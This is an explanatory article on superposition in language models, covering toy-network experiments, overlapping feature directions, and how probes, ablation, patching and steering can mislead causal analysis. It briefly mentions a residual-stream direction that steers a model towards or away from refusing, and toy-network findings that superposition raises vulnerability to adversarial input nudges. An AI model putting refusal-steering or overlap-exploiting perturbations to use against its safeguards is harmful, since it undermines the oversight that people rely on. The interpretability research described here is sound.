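# Superposition of concepts in large language models and how it complicates causal analysis

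## What it means to represent a concept and to test its causal role

Large language models are neural networks trained to predict text. As a model processes a passage, each layer computes long lists of numbers that encode information about the passage. In superposition, the network stores more concepts than a list has entries by using directions that overlap. Researchers who want to know why a model gave a particular answer often change one concept inside it and observe the output. Because the directions overlap, that change may alter other concepts too, so the experiment may not isolate the effect of the intended one.

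Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2025) write in *Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML* that in foundation models (large general-purpose models), and particularly in language models, "multiple meanings are entangled within a single representation", which complicates causal reasoning. They say vision models have the problem "to a lesser extent due to their structured data formats". The passage is three sentences long, in a position paper that mainly recommends causal methods for reconciling goals such as fairness, privacy and accuracy. They support the entanglement claim by citing *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which studied small networks trained on artificial data. They give no citation or measurement for the comparison with vision, and they do not explain which part of an image's format would keep concepts apart.

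A year later, in *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution*, the same six researchers (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) attribute superposition to foundation models in general, among which they include vision-language models. They drop their earlier sentence about vision models without explanation, which is too little evidence to call the omission a retraction. They also say that superposition limits how fine-grained a causal intervention can be, which pushes control towards constraints on the model's behaviour as a whole.

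### Activations, neurons and directions

An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input. We can treat this list as a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. Language models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a separate activation at each token's position.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer layer contains an attention module, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which transforms each position separately. Both read from a running vector called the residual stream and add their results back to it. The stream at any layer equals the vector for the input token plus everything that earlier modules have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Every module has to share this one vector, and its width is fixed.

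An MLP applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. This makes the individual coordinates special, and Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for coordinates of this kind. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, has 3,072 neurons in each MLP. The residual stream has no neurons in this sense, because an engineer could rotate the whole stream, build the reverse rotation into the weights that read from it, and get a model with the same outputs but completely different coordinates. Asking what the two-hundredth number in the stream represents therefore has little point, while the same question about an MLP neuron makes sense, even if the answer is often messy.

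A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and a concept is a feature that people can name, though Barez and colleagues also allow concepts that have no human name. Defining a feature more precisely is hard. Elhage and colleagues considered counting any function of the input, but that would admit odd mixtures such as "cat plus car". Counting only properties that humans understand seemed too narrow, since a network that predicts protein structure might well learn a chemical property that nobody has named. They leaned towards properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, but conceded that this definition is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues include a causal test in their definition, which requires a feature to predict the concept's presence and also influence the associated behaviour.

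How does a vector hold a feature? The usual working assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, is that each feature has its own direction in activation space. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the directions and f₁, f₂ and so on are the strengths of the features on a given input, the activation is approximately

h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

One reads off a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction, which means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. A neuron in the next layer already computes a weighted sum of this kind, so it can pick out the feature in a single step. The best-known example of features as directions comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The hypothesis that features are directions has exceptions, such as representations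 that only nonlinear transformations can unpack, and Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

### Rotated axes and crowded directions

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. Such neurons can exist without superposition, as a drawing with just two neurons shows. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar drawing.

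Let neuron 1 be the horizontal axis and neuron 2 the vertical axis, where both can take positive or negative values. Suppose the network stores "the text is in French" along the horizontal axis and "the text mentions a dog" along the vertical, so that each neuron tracks one concept. If we rotate both concept directions clockwise by 45 degrees, French lies along (0.71, −0.71) and dog along (0.71, 0.71). Both neurons are now polysemantic, because a French passage moves both of them and so does a passage about a dog. But the network has lost no information. The two directions are still at right angles, so their dot product is zero, and a reading along the French direction gives the strength of French exactly, however much the passage says about dogs. Rotating the axes clockwise by the same 45 degrees makes each coordinate track a single concept again.

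Compare a plane that has to hold three concepts, A, B and C, with their arrows at 120 degrees to one another. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions. No rotation of the axes can make all three arrows perpendicular, and neither can stretching or skewing them. The dot product of any two arrows (each of length one) is −½, and this has consequences for reading:

| Concepts present, at strength 1 | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C |
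|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | −½ | −½ |
| A and B | ½ | ½ | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings of −½ in the top row are interference, a false signal that one feature adds to the readout of another because their directions overlap. A ReLU removes them, so with one concept present the network recovers all three values perfectly. With two present, the ReLU leaves the right concepts at half their correct strength. When all three occur together, the arrows cancel, so the activation is zero and no readout method can distinguish this input from one with none of the concepts. The arrangement is worthwhile only if the concepts rarely occur together, that is, if they are sparse. Networks in the toy experiments learn such layouts through training alone.

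This crowded plane is an example of superposition, unlike the rotated pair of arrows. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson et al., 2026) defines superposition by two conditions. Each feature's direction must have a nonzero dot product with the direction of at least one other feature in the set, which rules out the rotated pair. There must also be a decoder that recovers every feature's value to within a chosen tolerance. Without this second condition, overlapping arrows would count as superposition even if nobody could recover the concepts from them.

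Shi and colleagues point out that a set of features can meet both conditions even when it is no larger than the number of dimensions. For example, two arrows at 60 degrees in a plane overlap, but a linear readout can still separate them fully if it uses different arrows from the ones that store the concepts. Such a pair fails the stricter test of Elhage and colleagues, who put the feature directions side by side as the columns of a matrix W and define superposition as WᵀW having no inverse. Having more features than dimensions guarantees this, and that case matters most for causal analysis. A researcher dealing only with rotated axes can separate the concepts once she finds the right directions, but when there are more features than dimensions, no linear change of axes can separate them, even if she knows every direction perfectly.

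The word "entangled" covers both situations, and nobody has a complete list of a real language model's features or their directions to check against. Barez and colleagues therefore still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They note that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, citing work by Lecomte and colleagues in which such neurons arose even though there were no more features than neurons.

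### Words with several senses

A neuron that responds to a word with multiple meanings does not necessarily represent multiple concepts. For example, a neuron that fires for both riverbanks and lenders may be detecting the word "bank", which is a single feature.

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how often this happens. They took 407 words with several senses and compared the MLP activations for pairs of sentences, varying separately whether the two sentences shared a word and whether they shared a meaning. In all nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, the same word with different meanings produced more similar activations than different words with the same meaning. In LLaMA-2-70B, the largest, the average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.117 when only the word was shared and 0.076 when only the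 meaning was. When they applied standard polysemanticity scores to these words, about 57% of the input pairs that activated a neuron flagged as polysemantic shared a word form.

Spelling therefore explains some, but far from all, of what researchers have counted as compressed concepts. The correction that Ait Hou and Hwa propose clears only about 10% of the flagged neurons in GPT-2, averaged over layers, though they describe this as a conservative lower bound. The effect also weakens with depth, as their measure of how far word form outweighs meaning drops from 0.74 to 0.29 across GPT-2's layers. This fits the finding in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) that deeper layers and attention help a model tell senses apart. Superposition arises because a network has more features than room to represent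 them separately, but even a network with unlimited room would have to deal with the ambiguous words in English.

### Information that is present and information that is used

If a researcher finds a direction that seems to represent a concept, what would show that the direction affects what the model does?

The easiest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from the model's activations. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. Write h for the activation and y for whether the model refuses. A successful probe shows that p(y | h) differs from p(y), meaning that knowing the activation helps predict refusal. This correlation does not establish that h causes refusal. An earlier layer might compute another concept, such as a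 hostile tone, that leaves a trace in h but causes refusal by a different route. The probe would predict refusal just as well, but changing h would not affect whether the model refuses.

A causal claim about a model's internals is a claim about what would happen if someone changed them. In the notation that Joshi and colleagues take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a causal claim about refusal concerns p(y | do(h := h′)), the probability of refusal when an experimenter sets the activation to h′ and lets the rest of the computation run. If this probability differs from the ordinary refusal rate, intervening at this point changes refusal under the conditions tested. The difference does not show that the experimenter has found the only mechanism for refusal, or that the result will hold for new prompts designed to get around it.

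A probe can detect a concept in a model's activations even when an intervention on those activations shows no causal effect. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) studies in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from worked examples in its prompt. Probes identified the task from the activations with 100% accuracy, but interventions at a single token position transferred the task to another prompt 0% of the time. Intervening at nearly all the positions together did produce transfer, so the information does play a causal role. A null result from an intervention shows only that editing that part alone had no effect, and the model may hold the same information in many places.

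Probes can also miss concepts that are present. Shi and colleagues give an example in which two concepts share a single number, which one raises to 1 and the other lowers to −1. If each concept appears independently on 5% of inputs, a decoder with a ReLU accounts for about 95% of the variance in each. The best linear probe accounts for half, however rare the concepts become. Superposition is therefore one reason why a poor score from a linear probe is weak evidence that a concept is absent.

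### Ablation, patching and steering

Three interventions recur in the experiments on language models. Ablation removes the contribution of a neuron or direction by setting it to zero or to its average value. Ait Hou and Hwa used average values to ablate groups of 142 neurons in GPT-2 that responded selectively to one sense of a word. They tracked perplexity, which rises as the model's predictions get worse. Ablating the neurons for one sense raised perplexity by 2.62 on sentences that used that sense and by 0.10 on sentences that used the other. The 0.10 increase is an off-target effect, a change in something the intervention was meant to leave alone.

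Activation patching replaces part of an activation with its value from another input. One might run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", then on the same sentence about the Colosseum, and copy part of the second run's activation into the first run. If the answer shifts from Paris towards Rome, that part carried information the model uses to choose the city. Binkyte and colleagues recommend ablation and patching as direct tests of what a model's components do.

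Steering adds a multiple of a feature direction to the activation, usually to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. Researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that steers a model towards or away from refusing, though Barez and colleagues caution that the model may also represent refusal in other ways.

These operations have different effects in the two drawings. In the rotated plane, ablating neuron 1 on a French passage with no dog in it lowers the French reading from 1 to ½ and changes the dog reading from 0 to −½. There is no superposition in this plane, so the off-target effect comes entirely from ablating along a neuron's axis instead of a concept's. Steering along the French arrow leaves the dog reading unchanged. In the crowded plane, adding one unit of A's arrow lowers the readings of B and C by half a unit each. The three arrows sum to zero, so the three readings always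 do too, and no edit within the plane can change one reading while leaving the other two unchanged.

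## Toy-network experiments that show how concepts come to share dimensions

Nobody can directly check how a language model arranges its features without a complete list of them. Elhage and colleagues therefore generated artificial data with known features and trained very small networks to pass the data through a layer too narrow to give every feature its own dimension. They then used the weights to determine which features each network had kept, and in which directions.

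### The data, the network and the loss

Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. At S = 0.9, a feature is active on one input in ten. In the basic experiments, all features have the same S and occur independently.

This design assumes that most features of real data are absent most of the time. For example, few words refer to Martin Luther King, and few patches of an image contain a dog's head. It also assumes that there are more features worth representing than neurons, and that some features help with the task much more than others. Each feature i therefore has an importance Iᵢ, which sets how heavily mistakes about it count in the loss (the error score that training reduces).

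The network compresses the n features into m numbers and then tries to rebuild them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W, written Wᵢ, is the direction along which the network stores feature i. To rebuild that feature, the network takes the dot product of h with the same column, adds a constant bᵢ (the bias) and applies the ReLU. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by importance:

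L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

For comparison, Elhage and colleagues also trained a linear version, which is the same network without the ReLU.

One set of runs used 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 30% less important than the one before. The length of a feature's column in the weight matrix is close to 1 if the network fully represents the feature and 0 if the network drops it. The linear network kept the five most important features in perpendicular directions and dropped the other fifteen. The ReLU network did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it kept more than five by letting their directions overlap. The less important features overlapped first, and at the highest sparsities all of them did, including the most important. Networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

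### Feature benefit and interference

Why does such a small change to the network make so much difference? For the linear version, Elhage and colleagues adapted an earlier result by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, which reduces the loss to two sums:

L ~ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

"Toy Models of Superposition" calls the first sum feature benefit. It is the loss from leaving features out, and it shrinks as the network represents more of them. The second sum is the loss from interference between features.

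Two equally important features in a single dimension show how these sums balance. Let W = [a, c], where |a| and |c| are the lengths given to the two features. The two sums add up to 1 + (1 − a² − c²)², which is never less than 1. The network already reaches 1 by storing the first feature and ignoring the second, with W = [1, 0]. If it stores both at full length, with W = [1, −1], the total rises to 2. Interference cancels any gain from the extra feature. The same is true in larger linear networks, where representing more features than dimensions gives no advantage.

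For the ReLU network, one can group the loss by the number of features active at once:

L = (1 − S)ⁿLₙ + … + (1 − S)Sⁿ⁻¹L₁ + SⁿL₀

Here L₁ is the loss from inputs with one active feature, L₂ the loss from inputs with two, and so on. When S is close to 1, nearly all the weight falls on L₀ and L₁. L₀ only penalises positive biases, so L₁ decides the arrangement. With the active feature at full strength, it is

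L₁ = Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(|Wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

The same two sums appear again, but the interference now passes through a ReLU, which removes negative false signals without changing positive readings, as it did for the three concepts in a plane. A negative bias can also remove small positive false signals, but it lowers the readings of features that are present. Overlapping features still cause errors when they occur together, but sparsity makes that rare.

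### Two features in one dimension

The arithmetic is simplest with features that are either on (1) or off (0), as in the example from Shi and colleagues in which two concepts share a single number. Here W = [1, −1], so h is the first feature minus the second, and each feature is active independently with probability p. The network reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). The alternative is to give the number to the first feature and always report the second as absent. At p = 0.05 the possible inputs are:

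| Active features | Probability | h when sharing | Squared error when sharing | Squared error when dropping the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 0.0475 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.0475 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0.0025 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Averaged over inputs, the loss is 0.05 if the network drops the second feature and 0.005 if the two features share a dimension. In general, if each feature occurs with probability p, these losses are p and 2p², so sharing gives the lower loss whenever p is below one half. Dropping a feature causes an error every time that feature occurs, while sharing causes errors only when both features occur together. Making the features ten times rarer therefore cuts the loss from dropping by a factor of ten and the loss from sharing by a factor of a hundred.

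Shi and colleagues point out that the comparison is slightly unfair to dropping, because a network could output the dropped feature's average value instead of zero. The average loss from dropping then falls to p(1 − p), or 0.0475 at p = 0.05, and this shared code has the lower loss only when p is below one third. However, the graded features that Elhage and colleagues used make sharing look better. If both features are active, each readout is wrong by the smaller of the two values, which is usually well below 1. The average loss is p/3 for dropping (with an output of zero) and p²/3 for sharing, so at p = 0.05 dropping has twenty times the loss of sharing instead of ten.

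Suppose the two features differ in importance, with the first at 1 and the second at I. If each feature is either on or off, and is on with probability p, the expected loss is Ip from dropping the second feature, p from dropping the first, and (1 + I)p² from having them share the dimension. At p = 0.05, sharing gives the lowest loss for any I between about 0.05 and 19. The range narrows to between 0.43 and 2.3 at p = 0.3 and disappears at p = 0.5. The network should represent only the first feature when I is below the range, and only the second when I is above it.

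Elhage and colleagues mapped these outcomes by training networks while varying the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and the probability that a feature is active from 1 down to 0.01. At each point they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The resulting phase diagram has three regions, where the network ignores the second feature, stores it in superposition or dedicates the dimension to it. The borders are mostly sharp and broadly match a calculation of which arrangement has the lowest loss. The best weights jump from one arrangement to another where their loss curves cross, so Elhage and colleagues compare the transition to a phase change in physics. Three features in two dimensions also gave sharp borders.

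The diagram leaves out at least one solution. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind calculated the exact expected loss for two features in one dimension, ignoring the bias. He found that when the features are dense and both important, the best weights can both be near 1/√2, so the network outputs the average of the two features as its estimate of each. He called this the "confused feature" regime. He also showed that the best weights change smoothly in part of the diagram, which explains a blurry patch near the point where the three regions meet. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that the diagrams look quite different with other activation functions. The exact borders are therefore of little use for predicting when a language model will share dimensions, but the difference between p and p² does not depend on them.

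### Opposite pairs, pentagons and other shapes

When a network has two dimensions for five features of different importance, the number it stores depends on how sparse the features are. When they are dense, it stores the two most important in perpendicular directions and drops the rest. At 80% sparsity, it drops only the least important and stores the other four as two opposite pairs at right angles to each other, so each stored feature can interfere only with its opposite. At 90% sparsity, it stores all five in a pentagon.

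The pentagon needs the bias as well as the ReLU. If the arrows have length 1 and one feature is fully active, that feature reads 1, its two neighbours read about 0.31 and the two features further round read about −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative readings but not the readings of 0.31. A network could remove those by lengthening the arrows until their squared length is 1.45 and setting every bias to −0.45. A single fully active feature would then read 1 and the others would read 0. But a feature at half strength would read only 0.28, and one below 0.31 would read 0. The trained networks used a slight negative bias and somewhat longer arrows, which left a little of both errors, false readings for neighbouring features and low readings for weak ones.

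To see whether larger networks formed similar shapes, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. They defined the dimensionality of a feature, roughly the share of a dimension it gets, as

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is the direction Wᵢ rescaled to length 1. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1. In an opposite pair each feature scores 1/(1 + 1) = ½, and in a triangle with arrows at 120 degrees each scores 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔. The scores of all the features together can never exceed the number of dimensions, according to a result by Scherlis and colleagues that Shi and colleagues cite.

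Elhage and colleagues found that the share of a dimension each trained feature received, which could be anything from 0 to 1, clustered at ¾, ⅔, ½, ⅖ and ⅜. These are the values for a tetrahedron, a triangle, an opposite pair, a pentagon and a square antiprism (a cube with its top face twisted). Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how electrons that repel one another would spread out on a sphere. The networks often combined small shapes in perpendicular subspaces, so a feature interfered only with the few others in its own shape.

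These shapes depend on the features being identical and independent. Making one of five features about 2.5 times rarer than the others collapsed the pentagon into two opposite pairs and left the rare feature with no direction. Networks also tended to give perpendicular directions to features that occurred together and opposite directions to features that never did. One network had ten dimensions and two sets of ten features, and the features in each set always occurred together. The directions within each set were nearly perpendicular, and the overlap was between the sets. If real models behave this way, concepts that often appear in the same passage may interfere with each other less than a count of features and dimensions would suggest.

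When the networks had too little room for perpendicular directions, however, they placed correlated features side by side, and at lower sparsity they merged each correlated pair into one direction for both. Shi and colleagues also describe later experiments by Prieto and colleagues in which correlated features formed clusters and rings and helped to reconstruct one another. Overlap is only harmful in the two-sum formula above, but it can be useful when the features it connects tend to be present together.

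Elhage and colleagues also tested whether small changes to the input could exploit the overlaps. Interference makes each readout depend slightly on many other features, so an attacker can nudge all of them at once and the false signals add up. They allowed changes of up to a tenth of the average input's length. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable, and the vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to such attacks on real networks, since other explanations exist.

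### Neurons that share a computation

In the experiments so far, the narrow layer has no ReLU, so its coordinates are not neurons in the sense used here. Elhage and colleagues first added neurons by applying a ReLU to h. With ten features and five neurons, each neuron stood for one feature when features were active at least half the time. When features were active 4% of the time or less, each feature corresponded to a different one of the ten possible pairs of neurons. But the task was still to copy the input, and the new ReLU did not help with that. When the neurons had trainable biases, training set them so that the ReLU had no effect.

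They therefore switched to a task that needs the ReLU, computing the absolute value of every feature. Active features now took values between −1 and 1, and the network had separate input and output weights:

h = ReLU(W₁x)

y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

Two neurons can compute an absolute value exactly, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The network learned this solution when it had three features and six neurons. The main experiment had 100 features but only 40 neurons, enough to compute the absolute values of 20 features this way.

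When features were active on every input, or on 30% of inputs, every neuron served a single feature. At 10%, a few neurons were slightly mixed. At 3%, a small number were highly mixed and handled the less important features, while the most important ones still had neurons of their own. At 0.1%, every neuron was highly mixed. Between these extremes, many neurons had a large weight for one main feature and smaller weights for others. The strongest activations of such a neuron come almost entirely from its main feature, so looking only at those would wrongly suggest that it had one meaning.

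Some of the mixed neurons worked in pairs. One neuron in such a pair might compute ReLU(2u − ½v), where u and v are two features, and send half its value to the output for |u| and twice its value to the output for |v|. If v is −1 and u is absent, the neuron's value is ½, so the output for |v| correctly receives 1 and the output for |u| receives a false signal of only ¼. If u is 1 and v is absent, the neuron's value is 2, so the output for |u| correctly receives 1 but the output for |v| receives a false signal of 4. The second neuron prevents the larger error by strongly inhibiting the output for |v| whenever u is positive, and the final ReLU turns the resulting negative number into zero. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement asymmetric superposition and found two instances of it in the network they examined most closely.

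The absolute-value experiment shows that a network can learn to do useful nonlinear computation with neurons that each respond to several features. It does not measure how much extra computation this sharing provides, because changing the sparsity changes the task, so losses at different sparsities can't be compared. The task is also very simple, since the absolute value of one feature never depends on another. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) includes this work among models that "involve almost no computation". *Compressed Computation* (2025) adds that a hidden layer narrower than the input forces features to share neurons, which makes it hard to distinguish computation in superposition from computation that has merely been compressed to fit.

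### What might carry over to real networks

Three outside groups used their own code to reproduce parts of the work before publication. Sachan and McGrath each reproduced the basic results and the phase diagrams, and Sachan also reproduced one of the main geometry plots. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reproduced the basic results, the clustering of features at particular fractions of a dimension, and the jumps between these fractions during training. These replications make a programming error very unlikely, but they used the same kind of artificial data, so they cannot show that real features behave the same way.

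Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over to real networks, along with the mixture of single-meaning and polysemantic neurons and perhaps the link to adversarial attacks. They were much less sure about the geometry and the training dynamics, and suspected that the regular shapes were partly a quirk of their set-up. They argued mainly that the toy results fit what researchers had seen in the neurons of image classifiers and language models. This match is fairly weak support, since polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition.

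A more basic uncertainty is whether features in real networks are sparse, since the whole argument for sharing dimensions depends on it. Hänni and colleagues considered it an open question whether a significant fraction of them are. Elhage and colleagues thought that many features in language models are extremely sparse. Their example was that language models have information about several of the paper's authors, who presumably appear in far fewer than one in a million tokens. A model that gave each such person a separate dimension would need an enormous number of dimensions.

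The researchers also removed superposition from the toy networks by adding a penalty on the size of the activations, but the loss went up because the networks dropped their less important features. They expected that doing the same in a real model with a fixed number of neurons would greatly reduce its performance.

### Storing features and computing new ones

A layer of a language model must both store features for later use and combine them into new ones, for example by detecting that a passage is both in French and about a dog. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved that combining features takes far more neurons than storing them.

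If only a few features are active at a time, the number that a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, so doubling the width roughly squares the number. The number it can compute grows more slowly. For tasks such as computing a chosen list of ANDs (outputs that are on only when both of two given features are), Adler and Shavit showed that n neurons can produce at most on the order of n²/log n output features, so doubling the width raises this limit roughly fourfold. The limit follows from how much information the weights can hold. Specifying which of the possible lists of m′ outputs a network should compute takes about m′ log m′ bits, and a layer of n neurons has only about n² weights to hold them. Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to this limit, so a layer can compute many more features than it has neurons.

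The limit applies to a design that must be able to compute any such list, given suitable weights. A single fixed task can need less. Hänni and colleagues studied the task of computing the AND of every pair of inputs. In their construction, each neuron receives a random subset of the features and becomes active when at least two of them are present. Averaging all the neurons that receive two particular features indicates whether both are present. Other active features can also activate some of these neurons, but the average is still close to the right answer if features are sparse. Each neuron therefore contributes to many ANDs rather than representing a single one.

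For inputs that are already in superposition, the required width grows roughly as the square root of the number of input features, while the number of ANDs grows as the square of the number of input features. These results hold for very large networks and provide little information about networks of practical size. In the version with separate inputs, Shi and colleagues calculate that one factor in the width formula is about 25 billion for a million features. Errors build up from layer to layer, so Hänni and colleagues added layers between computations to restore a clean copy of the features.

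Hänni and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random, untrained weights lets a suitable linear probe read any AND. So even if a probe finds "in French and about a dog" in a trained model, the model may never have learned that combination or used it for anything.

In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculated how wide a stored vector must be for separate output units to read every pairwise AND from it, when k of m features are active and m is far larger than k. With the best thresholds, a width of about 2k log m is enough to get every answer right on almost every input. Reducing the average number of wrong answers to zero takes about twice that width. This is because many ANDs depend on the reading of the same feature, so in the rare cases when interference badly distorts that reading, many answers are wrong at once.

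It is less clear whether training finds solutions like these. Shi and colleagues describe a series of experiments in which networks with 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 features. Braun and colleagues (2025) found that their network did better than one that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which suggested that their network was computing in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then showed that the set-up had accidentally mixed the features in the target, and that the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing.

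Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network on the corrected task. With squared error, it again handled only half the features. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes more, it handled all 100. Each feature used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron handled 10 to 12 features. When they moved one feature's activation pattern onto the neurons of another, the strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested.

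## Theory: why changing one overlapping concept changes others

When concepts share dimensions, a researcher may be unable to change one without changing the others. Part of the reason is geometric and applies to any network that stores features along overlapping directions and reads them with dot products. Whether the resulting errors are large enough to mislead her depends on what later layers do with them, and theory explains much less of that.

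### What a clean causal test needs

A structural causal model describes a system as a list of assignments, one for each variable:

Xᵢ := gᵢ(Paᵢ, Nᵢ)

Paᵢ stands for the variables that directly cause Xᵢ (its "parents"), and Nᵢ is random noise, independent of the noise in the other assignments. An intervention replaces one assignment and keeps the rest. Suppose a chatbot refuses a request if the request is harmful, and apologises if it refuses. To intervene on refusal, we replace its assignment with "always refuse". The chatbot now apologises more often, but the intervention doesn't change the rule for apologising or the harmfulness of the requests.

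This depends on the principle of independent causal mechanisms, under which changing one mechanism in a system neither influences the others nor gives information about them. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) applies this principle to the inside of language models.

The principle allows other variables to change. More refusals cause more apologies, for example, and a researcher may want to study that effect. Checking the activation she edited helps her distinguish such effects from off-target ones. Features in one activation have already been through the same layers, so changing one of them there should not change the stored value of another. If the reading of another feature changes immediately, the cause is how the network stores or reads the features. A change that appears several layers later could be either an off-target effect or a real consequence.

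### Ambiguous manipulations

Statisticians and philosophers met a similar problem long before anyone edited language models. Theories of causation usually assume that if we set exactly one variable, it does not matter how we set it. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, show that this can fail when the variable is a combination of others. In their invented example, researchers believe that high total cholesterol causes heart disease. They don't know that the total has two components, LDL, which causes the disease, and HDL, which prevents it:

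| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

A drug can bring total cholesterol to "medium" in two ways, one giving a 0.1 probability of heart disease and the other 0.8. With the proportions of high HDL and high LDL that Spirtes and Scheines assume, the rate in the whole population is about 0.48, so reaching the same target could protect patients or harm them. A randomised trial of one drug would produce only one of the two figures and wouldn't show that another drug might produce the other. Spirtes and Scheines suggest reporting the whole range or answering "can't tell".

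In another version of their example, heart disease depends only on total cholesterol. Setting the total to medium then gives a 0.3 probability of heart disease, no matter how the drug works. But the effect on a second disease, which depends on HDL alone, is still ambiguous.

A polysemantic neuron is like total cholesterol, because its value is a weighted sum of several features. Setting the neuron to zero fixes the sum without fixing the individual features. The comparison is imperfect because a researcher who edits an activation knows every number in it, and those numbers determine the model's output. Her edit becomes ambiguous when she describes it in terms of concepts, since many combinations of concepts can produce the same activation. This ambiguity doesn't matter if everything downstream depends only on the sum, as in the second version of the cholesterol example.

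### How one feature leaks into the reading of another

Write the activation as the sum of its active features, h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, and read feature i by taking the dot product with some readout direction vᵢ. Shi and colleagues split the result into a signal and what they call cross-talk:

vᵢ·h = (vᵢ·wᵢ)fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (vᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ

They include a third term for anything in the activation that the features do not account for, which we can set to zero here. If the network reads each feature along the same direction that stores it (a tied readout), and all directions have length one, the reading is

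rᵢ = fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ

The interference in the reading of feature i is therefore the sum, over all the other active features, of their strengths times their overlaps with i. From this we can work out what each kind of intervention does to the reading of feature i:

- Steering by δ units along w₁ changes it by δ(wᵢ·w₁).
- Projecting out w₁, which is ablation of a direction, changes it by −r₁(wᵢ·w₁).
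- Setting neuron k to zero changes it by −hₖ times the k-th entry of wᵢ.

The projection depends on r₁, the reading of feature 1, and not on f₁, its real strength, so it also removes whatever other features contributed to that reading.

For example, the three arrows at 120 degrees can be written as w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87), where each coordinate is a neuron. Only feature 2 is active, at strength 1.

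| Intervention | Activation afterwards | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Project out w₁ | (0, 0.87) | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| Steer by +w₁ | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Set neuron 2 to zero | (−0.5, 0) | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Projecting out feature 1's direction lowers the reading of feature 2 from 1 to 0.75, even though feature 1 is absent. The original reading of −0.5 for feature 1 came entirely from feature 2, and cancelling it has the same effect as adding half a unit of w₁. A researcher who saw some behaviour weaken after this ablation might wrongly conclude that feature 1 had contributed to it.

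Steering by one unit produces exactly the activation the network would compute for an input with features 1 and 2 both at full strength. The stored activation is therefore correct, and the error comes from the readout, which gives each feature a value of 0.5.

Setting the second neuron to zero loses information. If feature 3 had been active instead, the activation would have been (−0.5, −0.87), and the same edit would also have produced (−0.5, 0). Later layers therefore cannot distinguish feature 2 from feature 3 using this activation.

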